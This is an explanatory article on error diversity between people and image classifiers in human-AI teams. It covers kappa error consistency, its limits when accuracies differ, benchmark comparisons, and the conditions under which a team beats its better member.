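# Error diversity between humans and vision models in human-AI teams

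## What it means for a person and an image classifier to make different mistakes

Error diversity is the degree to which a person and an image classifier make mistakes on different images. It matters when the two work as a team, such as when an endoscopist reviews a video clip with a program's diagnosis beside it. If both are wrong on the same clips, neither can correct the other, but if they are wrong on different clips, the team has a chance to use the correct answer from whichever one is right.

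Image classification is the task of giving a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "car" or "oven". An image classifier is a program that does this, usually a neural network trained on a large collection of labelled pictures. The accuracy of a classifier or a person is the share of pictures they label correctly. Most classifiers also give every label on the list a confidence score between 0 and 1. The scores add up to 1, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score. Asking a person for a full list of scores is impractical, so Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, a study of human and machine answers to 4,800 images, had people rate their confidence in each answer as low, medium or high.

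Accuracy measures how many mistakes a person or classifier makes, but not which images they get wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared people with convolutional neural networks, then the standard design for image classifiers, on a task with sixteen categories. On ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images, both scored about 96%. Two judges with that score may miss the same four images in every hundred, or eight different ones between them. Steyvers and colleagues give examples of how much the mistakes can differ on photographs that they had degraded with visual noise. For some pictures, among them a bird, a boat and an oven, at most one of six people named the object correctly, and all six had low confidence, while at least four of five networks got it right. For other pictures, of cars, cats and bears, all six people answered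 correctly with high confidence, and at most one network did.

People and networks differ partly because they use different visual cues. An influential 2019 account held that convolutional networks rely on surface texture and people on shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes this. The researchers removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. When they cut photographs into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the tiles, which destroys local shape, people kept 76% of their accuracy and a conventionally trained network kept 28%. The same network design kept 62% when trained with a modern recipe, and CLIP, a model trained on images together with text, matched people at 76%. The cues also depended on the training data, as networks trained on medical images relied more on colour and those trained on aerial and satellite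 images relied more on texture. Higher accuracy does not necessarily close the gap. According to *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025), today's networks reach human-level accuracy through visual strategies and features that people do not use.

### Four outcomes for each image

Each image falls into one of four groups: the person and the model are both right, only the person is right, only the model is right, or both are wrong. The sizes of these groups show how much the two sets of mistakes overlap, which accuracy alone does not. If the person and the model are each 80% accurate on the same 100 images, each makes 20 mistakes. The table gives the group sizes for three ways those mistakes could be distributed across the images.

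| Number of images out of 100 | Independent errors | Identical errors | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 80 | 60 |
| Only the person right | 16 | 0 | 20 |
| Only the model right | 16 | 0 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Best-case team accuracy | 96% | 80% | 100% |
| Worst-case team accuracy | 64% | 80% | 60% |

Errors are independent when a mistake by one member doesn't change the probability that the other also makes one. If a person and a model each classify 80 of 100 images correctly and their errors are independent, we would expect both to be right on 64 images (0.8 × 0.8 × 100) and both to be wrong on 4 (0.2 × 0.2 × 100). If their errors are identical, both are wrong on the same 20 images and right on the other 80. If their errors overlap as little as possible, the model's 20 mistakes all fall on images the person gets right, and vice versa, so at least one of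 them is right on every image.

A team's best-case accuracy is the share of images that at least one member classifies correctly, and its worst-case accuracy is the share that both classify correctly. In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) describe these limits for a person advised by a machine. In the best case, the person takes all of the correct advice and none of the incorrect advice, and in the worst case does the reverse.

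The best and worst cases in the table add up to 160 in every column, and would for any pattern of errors, because each member is right on 80 images. The best case counts the images that at least one member gets right, and the worst case counts the images that both get right, so together they count every right answer once. Any change in overlap that raises the best case therefore lowers the worst case by the same amount. Going from identical to independent errors raises the best case by 16 points and lowers the worst case by 16. Diversity widens the range of possible results around the members' average accuracy, but the four counts don't determine where in that range a team's accuracy will fall.

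### How a team settles its disagreements

What fixes the result is how often the team sides with the right member when only one of them is right. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, a preprint on tasks with two possible labels, use this relation in one of their proofs:

team accuracy = share both right + (share in disagreement × rate at which the team follows the right member)

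A team that settles each disagreement by coin toss follows the right member half the time. In the example, it scores 64 + 32 × 0.5 = 80 when the errors are independent and 60 + 40 × 0.5 = 80 when they overlap as little as possible, the same as either member alone. Guo and colleagues show that random picking yields the average of the two accuracies, however diverse the errors are.

For two equally accurate members, the formula simplifies to their accuracy plus the share of cases on which they disagree times the amount by which the rate of following the right member exceeds one half. More disagreement therefore increases both the gain from a rate above one half and the loss from a rate below it. Suppose each member is 80% accurate. If the team follows the right member in 75% of disagreements, it reaches 88% with independent errors and 90% with the least overlap. If it does so in only 25%, it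 falls to 72% and 70%. With identical errors, it stays at 80% whatever it does. A rate above one half guarantees a gain only when the members are equally accurate. When one is better, the team needs a higher rate to beat that member.

A team with more diverse errors can still be less accurate. Suppose the person and the model are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and the team resolves 90% of its disagreements correctly, it scores 92.8%. If their errors overlap as little as possible but the team resolves only 75% of its disagreements correctly, it scores 90%. This could happen in practice because the rate may depend on the kind of errors the model makes. In experiments by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, people accepted opposing advice more readily from machines whose errors resembled human ones.

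In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) reanalysed a study in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of lesions in the colon and rectum, first alone and then with the output of an AI tool. Of the 10,580 judgements, the endoscopist and the tool were both right in 62.7%, only the endoscopist in 14.1%, only the tool in 10.2%, and neither in 13.0%. Alone, the endoscopists were 77% accurate and the tool 73%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 6% of judgements, so they were both wrong about twice as often as expected by chance. Error consistency, or kappa, is a standard way to express this excess as a single number.

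The endoscopist and the tool disagreed in 24.3% of judgements, and the final decision was correct in 69% of those. The formula gives an accuracy of 62.7 + 24.3 × 0.69, or about 79.6%, while the recorded accuracy of the final decisions was 80.2%. The difference comes from cases that the formula rules out, in which the endoscopist abandoned an answer that matched the tool's. This corrected a shared error in 245 judgements and replaced a shared correct answer with a wrong one in 173.

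The formula thus assumes that the team keeps any answer its members agree on and otherwise picks one of their two answers. With more than two labels, the members can give different answers that are both wrong, as when a person says "dog" and a model says "bear" for a picture of a cat. Such an image belongs with those that both get wrong, because "disagreement" in the formula covers only images on which exactly one member is right. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that a person and a model who exchange information can also arrive at a label that neither proposed at first. A team that does this could do better than the best case in the table.

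All four counts require the true label, which a team does not have when it makes a decision. The team can see when the person's and the classifier's answers differ, but not which one is right. When both give the same wrong answer, no disagreement prompts a second look.

### Pooling, deferral and advice

Researchers have built teams in three main ways, and each settles disagreements at a different point.

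In pooling, the person and the classifier answer separately, and a fixed or learned rule combines their answers. Steyvers and colleagues use a statistical model that takes in the person's label and confidence rating together with the classifier's scores for all labels. The combined answer depends heavily on confidence. When two people in their data gave different labels, the model assigned a higher probability of being right to the more confident person. This kind of rule needs a human answer for every image, and it needs some images with known labels to learn how much weight to give each member's confidence.

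In deferral, a rule sends each image either to the model or to the person. A common version accepts the model's answer when its confidence is high and sends the remaining images to the person. The person never labels the images that the model keeps, so nobody compares two answers. The formula still applies if one counts the answers that each member would have given. When only one of them would be right about an image, the rule has to choose that member in advance. Deferral is attractive because it saves human work. Campagner and colleagues call this a logic of delegation and distinguish it from arrangements in which both judgements are available and somebody has to integrate them.

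In the advice setting, the person sees the model's answer and makes the final decision. This is by far the most common design in research. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) collected 106 experiments on teams of humans and AI, and in more than 95% of the systems the human made the final choice after receiving the machine's input. The design also suits doctors and judges, who keep the right to decide. The person's judgement replaces the rule used in pooling and deferral, and it can fail in two directions. In the endoscopy data, the endoscopist 540 times gave up a right answer for the tool's wrong one and 251 times kept a wrong answer when the tool's was right. The 540 cases are unnoticed errors, meaning wrong model answers that became the team's answer because the person did not recognise them as wrong.

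Experiments in the advice setting can recover the four outcomes only if they record the person's answer before showing them the model's. The endoscopy study and the six other clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined all did this. When participants see the model's answer from the start, researchers have to estimate the unaided human answer from other participants or other images. They can then work out how accurate the person and the model each are, but not whether both were wrong on the same decision.

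### What counts as complementarity

Complementarity means that the team is more accurate than its best member alone. Vaccaro and colleagues call this synergy and distinguish it from augmentation, which requires only that the team be more accurate than the unaided human. They illustrate the difference with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design for several tasks. In classifying images of birds, people alone reached 81%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%, so the team beat its best member by nine points. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone reached 55%, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. Working with the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but the AI alone was more accurate than the team.

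Ferrario and colleagues define complementarity in terms of loss, a general measure of error. A team achieves it on a set of cases if the team's loss is smaller than the better member's. They also list what this definition leaves out. Complementarity is a yes-or-no property, so gains of a tenth of a point and ten points both qualify. It is relative, so a poor judge and a poor model can achieve it and still be wrong most of the time. It also ignores the time and effort that the collaboration takes.

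Some studies set a different test. Steyvers and colleagues use the term "complementarity" only when a pair of one human and one model beats both a pair of humans and a pair of models. They compare pairs with pairs because a second judge of any kind can help. In their data, two people outperformed one because the more confident of the two tended to be right. So when a person and a model together beat the better of the two alone, the gain may come only from having a second opinion, which another person might have provided just as well. Comparing pairs with pairs isolates the benefit of combining human and machine, and this test is usually harder to pass. When Steyvers and colleagues paired people with AlexNet, an old and comparatively weak network, the result did not always exceed that of two people.

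## Comparing human and model mistakes image by image

Error consistency, or kappa, is a single number that measures how much more often two judges' errors coincide than expected by chance. Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure how much two raters agree on labels. Geirhos and colleagues adapted it in 2020 to compare people with neural networks, using only whether each judge was right or wrong on each image, regardless of the label given.

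### From overlap to kappa

The calculation starts with the observed overlap, the share of images on which both judges are right or both are wrong. In the earlier example, a person and a model each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. Their observed overlap is 68% if their errors are independent (64 images both right, 4 both wrong), 100% if they make errors on the same images, and 60% if they never make an error on the same image.

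The observed overlap is hard to interpret by itself, because accurate judges overlap a lot whichever images they get wrong. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, give the example of two judges who are each 95% accurate. Their observed overlap is at least 90%, even if they never miss the same image.

The next step is therefore to work out how much overlap chance alone would produce. If the two accuracies are p₁ and p₂, independent judges are both right on a share p₁p₂ of the images and both wrong on a share (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so

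expected overlap = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Kappa compares the two quantities:

kappa = (observed overlap − expected overlap) / (1 − expected overlap)

The numerator is the overlap beyond chance, and the denominator is what this excess would be if the judges overlapped on every image. Kappa is 0 when errors are independent, 1 when they are identical, and negative when the judges overlap less than expected by chance. If each judge is 80% accurate, the expected overlap is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, which gives the following values.

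| | Independent errors | Identical errors | Least overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed overlap | 68% | 100% | 60% |
| Expected overlap | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Kappa | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Images in disagreement | 32% | 0% | 40% |

Kappa cannot fall below −0.25 in this example. Two judges who are each right on 80 of 100 images must both be right on at least 60 of them, so the observed overlap is at least 60%. Kappa reaches −1 only when both judges are right exactly half the time and never on the same image.

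The last row of the table follows from kappa. An image is in disagreement when exactly one judge is right, so the share of such images is 1 minus the observed overlap. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

share in disagreement = (1 − kappa) × (1 − expected overlap)

A team's best-case accuracy is the average of the human's and the model's accuracies plus half the share of images that only one of them gets right. Its worst-case accuracy is the same average minus half that share. So for given accuracies, a lower kappa means a wider range between worst and best case.

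In the endoscopy data, the observed overlap was 75.7%, compared with about 62% expected if errors were independent, so kappa was about 0.36. The best-case accuracy was 87%, but would have been 94% with independent errors.

Kappa does not show why errors coincide. Two judges may use the same misleading cue, or the image may be too blurred for anyone to identify. Either situation raises kappa and leaves the team with no correct answer to choose.

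Kappa is also closely related to error correlation, the correlation between two yes-or-no variables that record whether each judge erred. Kappa and error correlation are equal when the judges are equally accurate, and otherwise kappa is closer to zero. For example, if a person is 80% accurate, a model is 95% accurate, and the person is wrong on every image that the model gets wrong, the error correlation is 0.46 and kappa is 0.35.

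### What happens when one judge is better

In that example, 0.35 is also the highest kappa possible. The model makes only 5 mistakes in 100 and the person makes 20, so on at least 15 images one is right and the other is wrong. In general, the observed overlap can't exceed 1 minus the difference between the two accuracies. The table shows how this limits kappa as the model improves and the person stays at 80%.

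| Model's accuracy | Lowest possible kappa | Highest possible kappa | Images only the person gets right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | −0.25 | 1 | 16% |
| 90% | −0.15 | 0.62 | 8% |
| 95% | −0.09 | 0.35 | 4% |
| 99% | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.8% |

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, show that kappa is at most (1 − d)² / (1 + d²), where d is the difference between the accuracies. A difference of 20 percentage points limits kappa to 0.62, and one of 60 points limits it to 0.12.

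Because of these limits, the same kappa can mean different things for different teams. If both members are 80% accurate, a kappa of 0.35 means that one is right and the other wrong on about 21% of images, split evenly, so each could correct the other on about 10 images in 100. If the model is 95% accurate and the person is still 80% accurate, the same kappa means that the person is never right where the model is wrong, and so cannot correct any of its mistakes, even though a kappa of 0.35 would usually be considered a fairly low overlap.

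Kappa is uninformative when either judge has perfect accuracy. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that kappa is 0 whenever one judge makes no mistakes. For example, a perfect model and a person of accuracy p overlap on every image that the person gets right, so the observed overlap is p. The expected overlap is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is also p, so kappa is 0, the same value as for two independent judges who each make many errors. If both judges are perfect, the formula divides by zero. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) makes the related point that a model's kappa with people must approach 0 as its accuracy approaches 100%.

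Klein and colleagues also explain kappa with a hypothetical model that copies the person's outcome (right or wrong) on some share of the images and answers independently on the rest. If the model and the person are equally accurate, kappa is the share copied. A kappa of 0.25 between two judges with 80% accuracy corresponds to one copying the other's outcome on a quarter of the images.

When the person and the model have different accuracies, kappa is the share copied multiplied by 2a(1 − a) / (a + b − 2ab), where a is the person's accuracy and b is the model's. This factor equals 1 when the accuracies match or when a is one half, whatever the value of b. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend testing people on a set of images that they get about half right. Otherwise, a model that is more accurate than people may score as less similar to them just because it makes fewer mistakes.

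### The 2020 comparison of people and networks

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues applied kappa to images and human answers from an earlier experiment. Ten observers saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The experiment used three kinds of altered images. Cue-conflict images give an object the surface texture of something else, so its shape and texture point to different categories. Edge images look like line drawings, and silhouettes show the object filled in with black. Each observer judged 1,280 cue-conflict images, 160 edge images and 160 silhouettes. Ordinary ImageNet photographs, judged by only two observers, served as a baseline.

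Sixteen convolutional networks classified the same images, including AlexNet from 2012 and several versions of ResNet and DenseNet, two families of much deeper networks. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, also classified them. Each network gives probabilities for ImageNet's 1,000 narrow labels. To get an answer in 16 categories, the researchers averaged the probabilities of all the labels in each category, such as all dog breeds, and took the category with the highest average.

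The table gives kappas for the cue-conflict images. The last column is not in the paper but is calculated from the kappas and the average accuracies on these images, which were 77.5% for the ten people and 18% or 19% for each of the three networks.

| First judge | Second judge | Kappa | Images on which only the second judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Another person | 0.331 | about 12% |
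| Person | AlexNet | 0.080 | about 2% |
| Person | ResNet-50 | 0.068 | about 2% |
| Person | CORnet-S | 0.066 | about 2% |
| ResNet-50 | CORnet-S | 0.711 | about 4% |

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people and these networks very probably use different strategies. The networks made many of the same mistakes as one another. The highest kappa between two networks was 0.793, for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, even though they have 121 and 18 layers respectively, connected in different ways. The researchers point out that this overlap makes combining several networks less useful than one would hope, because combining them helps when their errors are independent.

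More accurate networks did not consistently make errors more like people's. Across the sixteen networks, ImageNet accuracy was unrelated to kappa with people on cue-conflict and edge images, positively related on silhouettes, and negatively related on ordinary photographs.

The kappas between people and networks are low partly because their accuracies differ so much. The scoring treats the object's shape as the right answer, so a network that goes by texture is marked wrong on most cue-conflict images. The resulting accuracy gap of almost 60 points limits kappa between ResNet-50 and a person of average accuracy to about 0.12. The measured kappa, 0.068, is more than half of that maximum. On edge images, people averaged 87% and ResNet-50 scored 14%, which lowers the limit to about 0.05.

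The last column also shows that kappa is a misleading guide to choosing a partner. ResNet-50 would be right where a person is wrong on only about 2 of every 100 images, compared with about 12 for a second person, because the network is so often wrong itself. Yet going by kappa alone, ResNet-50 looks like a much better complement to a person than a second person does.

The networks in this study are now outdated. They were all trained only on ImageNet and were far less accurate than people on altered images. Models that match people's accuracy there allow a fairer test of whether models and people make mistakes on the same images.

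### The 2021 benchmark

Geirhos and colleagues provided part of that test a year later with a benchmark called model-vs-human. They recorded 85,120 answers from 90 observers on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches and images with noise, blur, rotation, reduced contrast or false colours. Older human data existed for twelve of the sets, but different observers had seen different images, so the team could not use it to compare one person's errors with another's. They therefore collected new answers by showing the same images to several people.

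They tested 52 models. Twenty-four were standard networks trained on ImageNet. The others included vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and models trained on far more data, such as CLIP (400 million images) and Noisy Student (300 million images). The researchers calculated kappa between each model and each observer separately for each condition (one type and strength of alteration), then averaged over observers, conditions and image sets. If they had pooled lightly and heavily blurred images, kappa would have risen simply because everyone makes more errors on the heavily blurred ones.

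The best models now matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets, but their kappas with people remained well below the kappas between people. On twelve sets, more accurate models did not have higher kappas with people. On the other five (sketches, edges, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and blurred images), kappa rose almost in step with accuracy.

This split probably arises partly because unequal accuracies limit how high kappa can be. On the five sets, people were more accurate than most models, so each improvement brought a model's accuracy closer to the human level and raised the highest kappa it could reach. On the twelve sets, models had already overtaken people, and further improvement widened the gap in accuracy. Qian and colleagues suggest something similar about the models trained on very large datasets, whose kappas with people improved the most.

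Accuracy isn't the whole explanation, though. Noisy Student was more accurate than people overall, but its errors were not very similar to theirs. CLIP had the highest kappa with people and came close to the human level on every measure in the study. On sketches, some models trained on large datasets made errors more like people's than like those of standard networks, which no earlier model had done.

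The researchers suggest that training data affect which images a model gets wrong more than network design does. Models trained on similar images may learn the same shortcuts, such as relying on a background that usually appears with a certain object. If so, two copies of one network trained on different data should share fewer errors than two different networks trained on the same data. The researchers found evidence for this prediction. Switching to a different network design is therefore an unreliable way for a team to get a model with different errors.

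### How many images a reliable kappa needs

None of these kappas came with a margin of error for the individual model, so Klein and colleagues estimated one by bootstrapping, a standard method for estimating uncertainty from existing data. A computer takes a list of, say, 400 images with the recorded outcomes for both judges, draws 400 images from it at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa. It does this thousands of times. The range that holds the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

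In their simulations, with a true kappa of 0.5, the interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 images, which is roughly the difference the 2021 benchmark found between people and machines. Intervals are wider when a judge is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. In those cases the estimate is also too low on average, because some of the random draws contain no mistakes by one judge, and kappa is then 0.

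Each condition in the 2021 benchmark has between 160 and 640 images. Klein and colleagues reran the benchmark's entire calculation 10,000 times with resampled answers to see which conclusions would hold. The main conclusion held, as people were still clearly more consistent with one another than any model was with people. The order of the models was less certain, because each model's interval overlapped with that of its neighbour in the ranking. The average rank correlation between the original ranking and the resampled ones was 0.88, where 1 would mean an identical order. The ranking is therefore informative as a whole, though not about small differences between two models.

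Klein and colleagues reached a similar result for Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their resemblance to the brain and uses these same kappas as one component. The benchmark doesn't store the models' individual answers, so they simulated them with their copying model, under assumptions about each model's accuracy. A transformer trained with the CLIP method kept first place, but any of the others in the top ten could have been second.

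They advise researchers to collect at least 1,000 answers per judge and to choose images on which accuracy is around 75% and not above 90%. The edge and silhouette experiments of 2020 had 160 images each, so differences of a few hundredths between networks on those images are weak evidence that the networks differ. The same caution applies to a hospital or company choosing among several classifiers by how much their errors differ from those of its staff. With a few hundred labelled cases, it could distinguish a model that shares most of its staff's errors from one that shares few, but probably could not rank models that share similar numbers of them.

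### Looking behind the answers

Even with enough images, kappa mixes how similarly two judges weigh the evidence in an image with how readily each gives a certain answer. Signal detection theory, a standard framework in the study of perception, separates the two. Suppose a judge must decide whether a picture shows a cat or a dog, and answers "cat" if the strength of the evidence for "cat" exceeds a threshold. Two judges may rank all the pictures in the same order, from most to least cat-like, and still make different errors because one sets a higher threshold.

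Decision variable correlation is the correlation between two judges' evidence strengths across images, so it does not depend on their thresholds. It is the same kind of measure as the latent correlation that Steyvers and colleagues estimated from answers to noisy photographs, and neither can be used interchangeably with kappa.

Qian and colleagues estimated the strength of evidence from recordings of two macaque monkeys' brains, not from human answers. The recordings covered 100 neurons per monkey in V4 and IT, two brain areas that process objects, as the monkeys looked at 3,200 images in eight categories. For each pair of categories, Qian and colleagues found the combination of neural signals that best separated the two, and used each image's position along the resulting line as the strength of evidence. They did the same with the internal signals of neural networks, and corrected for noise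 by checking how well one half of the signals agreed with the other.

The correlation between the two monkeys was about 0.57. For 43 networks trained on ImageNet, the average correlation with the monkeys was 0.29. More accurate networks were less similar to the monkeys. Models trained on larger datasets averaged 0.24, which conflicts with the 2021 benchmark, where large training sets brought models' errors closer to those of people.

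Qian and colleagues reanalysed the edge images from the 2020 study to learn why the results differed, and found two causes. The first was that pairs with very different accuracies had low kappas, much as the mathematical limit requires. They conclude that this at least partly explains the low kappas between people and networks. The second was that averaging the probabilities of ImageNet's narrow labels made the networks strongly favour certain categories. Because all the networks had this bias, they shared many errors, which raised the kappas between them. When the researchers replaced the averaging with a classifier fitted to the networks' internal signals, these high kappas largely disappeared.

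Geirhos and colleagues had called their averaging rule optimal and published a derivation. The two positions are compatible because they serve different purposes. Qian and colleagues measured what information a network holds about an image, which is the right comparison for a theory of vision. A team has to work with the answers the network gives, including any bias towards certain labels, so the errors matter whatever their cause. The result from Qian and colleagues is also useful to a team, because if two models share errors due to how someone converts their outputs into labels, changing the conversion may be enough to make the errors differ, without training a new model.

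The monkey data support the view that networks and primates process images differently even after accounting for accuracy, but they are weak evidence about people. The study used only two monkeys, which viewed the images without having to classify them, and Qian and colleagues warn that the objects may not have mattered to the monkeys as they do to humans.

### Agreement on the wrong label

Kappa also doesn't depend on which wrong answers the judges gave. If the person calls a cat "dog" and the model calls it "bear", that counts as overlap, just as if both had said "dog", although only identical answers would hide the error from a team. With 16 categories and wrong labels picked at random, two judges who are both wrong would choose the same label once in 15 times. Real mistakes tend to be between similar objects, such as cars and trucks, so identical wrong answers are likely to be more common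 than that.

Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?*, compared wrong labels directly. They started from a confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a judge gave each of the 16 possible answers for each of the 16 true categories. The cells where the answer differs from the truth number 240, and each judge's mistakes spread over them in a particular pattern. The researchers turned the counts into shares that add up to 1 and measured how far apart two patterns p and q were with the Jensen-Shannon distance:

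distance = √[ ( D(p, m) + D(q, m) ) / 2 ]

Here m is the average of the two patterns, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The distance is 0 when the patterns are identical. Because it uses shares, it does not change merely because one judge makes more mistakes than another.

They calculated two versions. The class-wise distance is based only on which categories a person or model tends to get wrong, and the inter-class distance is based on all 240 combinations of true category and wrong answer. On images whose texture had been replaced, a vision transformer had a higher kappa with people and a smaller class-wise distance from them than a ResNet did. But the ResNet had a smaller inter-class distance, meaning its wrong answers were more like people's. Across the models they tested, the inter-class distance did not correlate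 with kappa. A model can therefore fail on the same kinds of images as people and still give different wrong answers.

Both distances have a weakness for studying teams because they compare totals, not individual images. Two judges may each mistake one cat in ten for a dog without ever mistaking the same cat. Klein and colleagues mention a newer variant proposed by Goel and colleagues in 2025 for comparing language models. It applies kappa to the answers themselves and adjusts the chance term for each judge's accuracy. It therefore reflects whether two judges gave the same wrong answer to the same item, which is closer to what a team needs to know.

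### Newer models

CLIP, the best model in the 2021 benchmark, was new at the time. Models have since become much more accurate on distorted images, and researchers have measured kappa for some of them.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six image distortions that were unlikely to occur in training images collected from the web, such as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures, or geometric shapes covering the object. The study tested 58 models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 categories. The best model in the main results averaged 67.5% accuracy, compared with 47.0% for the average person and 55.2% for the best one. Two general-purpose models that take both images and text, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 54.1% and 50.2%.

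The kappas between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4 according to the main text, and from 0.15 to 0.45 according to the plot's caption. Older models had kappas in about the same range on other images, so Li and colleagues concluded that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Only one person saw each image in the experiment, so we can't calculate kappa between people or tell whether the models' 0.4 is far from the human level on these images. Li and colleagues also compared each model with the full list of human answers, apparently combining mild and severe distortions, which tends to raise kappa, whereas the 2021 benchmark averaged over separate conditions. Large differences in accuracy also limited kappa. On images with a checkerboard of light and dark squares, the model with the highest overall average scored 97.2%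 and the average person 53.1%, so kappa for that pair could be at most about 0.06 on those images alone.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (March 2026) compared people and models on images with increasing levels of several distortions. For almost all models, kappas were higher between people than between people and the model, so one person's mistakes were a better guide to another person's mistakes than to the model's. The difference between people and models on distorted pictures of objects has not closed.

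The strongest sign of convergence comes from a different task, Gestalt grouping, which is the way people see separate elements as belonging together. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested 45 models on it. The strongest frontier models had kappas of 0.54 to 0.59 with people, above the average for two people and within the upper part of the human range. Greater accuracy did not guarantee this agreement. SigLIP, which like CLIP learned from images paired with text, was more accurate than people. But the correlation between its right answers and the share of people who got each item right was only 0.53, compared with 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model from Anthropic.

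The measure allows a model to be more consistent with people than people are with one another. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* describes how this can happen in the 2021 benchmark, where the human figure is an average over pairs of observers. Each person has lapses that nobody else shares, and these lower the kappas between people. A model that is right on the images most people find easy and wrong on those most people find hard would agree with each observer better than the observers agree with each other.

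The Gestalt result suggests that human-AI teams have less to gain, because a model that fails on the same items as most people seldom corrects them. It doesn't show that the same holds for photographs or medical scans. No one appears to have published kappas for the strongest vision-language models of 2026 on ordinary object recognition alongside kappas between people. Such a study would need images that are hard for both people and models, since a model that is almost never wrong has a kappa near 0 with everybody.

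## When combining two imperfect judges improves accuracy

A team with one stronger member can always match that member by following it on every image. Complementarity requires doing better than this. Suppose a person is right on 80% of images and a model on 90%, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 images, both are right on 72, only the model on 18, only the person on 8, and neither on 2. Always following the model gives 72 + 18 = 90 correct answers. The team beats the model only if it follows the correct member on more than 18 (69%) of the 26 images where only one is right.

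The two kinds of disagreement always differ in size by the gap between the members' accuracies, here 18 − 8 = 10 images. This gives a general formula for the rate at which a team must follow the right member to match its better one:

required rate = 1/2 + (difference in accuracy) / (2 × share in disagreement)

Error diversity lowers the required rate because it makes the person and the model disagree more often. If the two in the example are wrong together on 5 images instead of 2, they disagree on 20 and must settle 75% of these correctly. If they are never wrong together, they disagree on 30 and need only 67%. In the endoscopy data, the endoscopists were about four percentage points more accurate than the tool and the two disagreed in 24.3% of judgements, so the required rate was 58%. The final decisions were correct in 69% of the disagreements, which is above that rate.

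The next table shows how the requirement changes as the model improves, with the person still at 80% and independent errors.

| Model's accuracy | Images in disagreement | Required rate | Team accuracy if it settles 75% of disagreements correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 88.0% |
| 90% | 26% | 69% | 91.5% |
| 95% | 23% | 83% | 93.3% |
| 99% | 20.6% | 96% | 94.7% |

With the same skill at settling disagreements, a person adds eight points to the accuracy of an equally accurate model and 1.5 points to that of a 90% accurate model, but lowers the accuracy of a 99% accurate model by more than four points. In the last case, out of 1,000 images, the person is right and the model wrong on only 8, while the model is right and the person wrong on 198. Even if the person corrects all 8 of the model's mistakes, wrongly overruling it on 8 of those 198 images cancels the gain. So a person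 can improve on a very accurate model only by overruling it rarely and almost always for good reason.

The calculation also applies to any group of images separately. A model that is 99% accurate overall may be much less accurate on some group, such as images from a new type of scanner, and a person may still meet the requirement there.

### How much pooling can gain

The required rate is how well a team must choose. Steyvers and colleagues worked out how well a pair could choose if it combined its evidence in the best possible way. In their model, each judge has a score for the strength of the evidence for each possible label of an image, and tends to pick the label with the highest score. The scores follow normal distributions (bell curves) of equal width, with a higher average for the true label than for the wrong ones. A judge's sensitivity is the gap between the two averages divided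 by the width. The latent correlation r measures how strongly two judges' scores for the same label rise and fall together, beyond what the true label explains.

If the judges have sensitivities a and b, the pair's sensitivity is given by

pooled sensitivity² = (a² + b² − 2rab) / (1 − r²)

The pair's accuracy depends only on this quantity and on the number of labels, and it rises with sensitivity. If b is the larger of the two sensitivities, subtracting b² shows how much the pair gains over its better member:

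pooled sensitivity² − b² = (a − rb)² / (1 − r²)

A square cannot be negative, so the best possible rule never does worse than the better member. It does better unless a = rb. When the two sensitivities are equal, the first formula simplifies to 2a² / (1 + r), which is larger than a² for every r below 1.

In a task with two labels, accuracy is Φ(sensitivity / √2), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. An accuracy of 80% corresponds to a sensitivity of about 1.19. The table applies the formula to two judges who are each 80% accurate. The three middle columns are calculated from the same model.

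| Latent correlation | Error correlation | Images in disagreement | Rate at which the best rule follows the right member | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 32% | 76% | 88% |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 25% | 67% | 84% |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 17% | 61% | 82% |

Latent correlation reduces the gain because the judges disagree on fewer images and their remaining disagreements are harder to settle. Two judges with similar evidence usually disagree only when that evidence is weak. Latent correlations of 0.4 and 0.7 are well above the error correlations of the same pairs.

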